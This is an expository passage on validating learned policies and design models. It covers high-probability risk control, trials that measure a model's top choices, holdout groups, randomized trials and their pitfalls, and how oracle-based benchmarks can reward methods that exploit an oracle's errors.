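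The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues also holds only on average. A method that allows a 10% risk could produce a policy with no risk half the time and one with a 20% risk the other half. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead control the chance that the deployed policy's risk exceeds the limit. They estimate how large the worst underestimate of risk among the candidate policies is likely to be, and add that margin to every estimate. With a limit of 10% and a margin of 3 points, a policy with an estimated risk of 6% passes and one with 8% does not. If none passes, the old safe policy stays in use.

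Guo and colleagues tested this method on tasks including cancer diagnosis and choosing investments, and it had the lowest risk of the methods compared. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds of data, and only if every policy gives every action some minimum probability. That excludes a policy that always takes one action, like the one in the 100-action example.

### Measuring what the model chooses

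A small trial that imitates deployment does not require probability ratios. Ma and Zhao repeatedly draw a pool of options and measure only the one the model scores highest. If the model seriously overrated that option in 1% of rounds, about 300 rounds would have only a 5% chance of showing no such error. So 300 rounds without one are good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

Measuring random options is much less efficient than measuring the model's favourites. When a model picks its favourite from a pool of 100 options, it may overrate that favourite up to 100 times as often as it overrates a random option. Ruling out a 1% failure rate among favourites therefore requires showing that the model overrates fewer than one random option in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 measurements.

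Checks on random options can also fail to distinguish a good model from a useless one. Ma and Zhao used the same procedure to train two models to choose settings for a classifier. One overrated 24.7% of random options and the other 25.2%. When each model chose the option it rated highest out of 1,000, the first never seriously overrated its choice and the second always did.

Once a model has passed the trial, it can save a lot of work. In a search for neural network designs in the top 1%, Ma and Zhao needed 25 times fewer measurements per success than random search did. The saving was 14-fold for a campaign of 100 designs when the training data and the trial were counted. But the trial's result applies to only one trained model and one source of options, so the trial has to start again if the model is retrained or the options change.

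### Comparing policies after deployment

After deployment, the simplest check is to compare the realized gain with a prediction recorded in advance, as the acceptance ratio in trust-region optimization does. In one of Ma and Zhao's searches, a model trained only on below-average options predicted a value of 0.43 for its choice, but the realized value was 0.34.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes. If defaults fall from 8% to 6% after a lender adopts a new model, the economy may have improved, and the old model might have done equally well. Accurate predictions aren't enough to show a real improvement either, because a model can help cause the outcomes it predicts, as the hospital mortality model did.

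Keeping a small random group on the old policy solves both problems, because the two groups face the same economy and differ only in policy. This *holdout* measures the old policy's current performance, unlike the random acceptances a lender uses to collect training data. If 5% of 100,000 people stay on the old policy and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.0145, compared with 0.0063 for an even split. A small holdout is less precise, but it leaves fewer people on the worse policy if the new one really is better, and it can continue for years to show whether a gain lasts.

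A randomized trial with equal groups gives the most precise comparison for a given number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of Δ when outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about 16σ²/Δ² people. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,600 people per group, but a gain of 1.54 requires only seven. Trying the policy on a few random cases can therefore expose a large false improvement.

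Such a trial also avoids the problem of selective labels if it measures an outcome that is known for every case. A lender, for example, knows its profit on every applicant, which is zero for those it rejects, so it can compare the average profit per applicant under the two policies.

Randomized trials have their own weaknesses:

- Selection bias returns if an institution tests many policies and reports the best one. With 20 worthless policies and a standard error of 0.1, the best measured gain averages 0.19. A second trial of the winner would remove this bias.
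- The old policy's group may feel the effects of the new policy, for example when both groups compete for the same loans or when the institution retrains the old model on the new policy's data.
- People may not change their behaviour for a rule that affects only a few of them, so a small trial can miss the response to full deployment. Randomizing whole cities would capture more of that response, but it leaves far fewer units to compare.
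- Some outcomes, such as default on a long loan, take years to appear.

### Benchmarks that use a fitted model as the judge

Researchers who develop design methods rarely have a laboratory to test each proposal. Many benchmarks therefore train a model, called an *oracle*, on a dataset and treat its predictions as the truth. The design method learns from the same dataset or part of it, so the oracle may have little data in the regions where the method makes its mistakes. If both err in the same direction there, the benchmark counts a false improvement as a real one.

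The scoring rule can make this worse, because benchmarks often judge a method by the highest oracle score among 128 proposals. If all 128 had a true value of zero and the oracle's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would still average about 2.6. A method that proposes stranger designs would score higher because the oracle's errors on them are larger.

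In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of oracle affects the ranking of 12 design methods. When they retrained the same oracle with five random seeds, three different methods came first on a fluorescent protein design task, depending on the seed. They then compared three oracles with different architectures. The method that came last under two of them came second under the third.

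A stable ranking was not necessarily reliable either. On a DNA task, one method ranked first under all five seeds, but Surana and colleagues attribute this to the method exploiting the oracle's poor predictions on unfamiliar sequences. They propose adding biophysical checks of whether a sequence is plausible, which would also keep many unfamiliar sequences from reaching the oracle.

Another solution is to use problems where every answer is known. One dataset gives the measured binding activity of all 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, so a benchmark can look up the activity of any proposed sequence. Design-Bench, which Qian and colleagues used, contains this task as well as tasks with fitted oracles. Artificial functions, such as those Prinster and colleagues used, also give exact answers.

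These problems are smaller or simpler than the ones that matter most. The fluorescent proteins in Surana and colleagues' test have 237 positions with 20 possible amino acids each, far too many combinations to measure. According to the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), evaluation becomes more expensive and the underlying mechanisms less well understood as benchmarks move from artificial functions to real systems and then to scientific design.

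Even laboratory results need an independent check. Ma and Zhao describe an autonomous laboratory, guided by a model's rankings of candidate crystals, that reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the same evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known.
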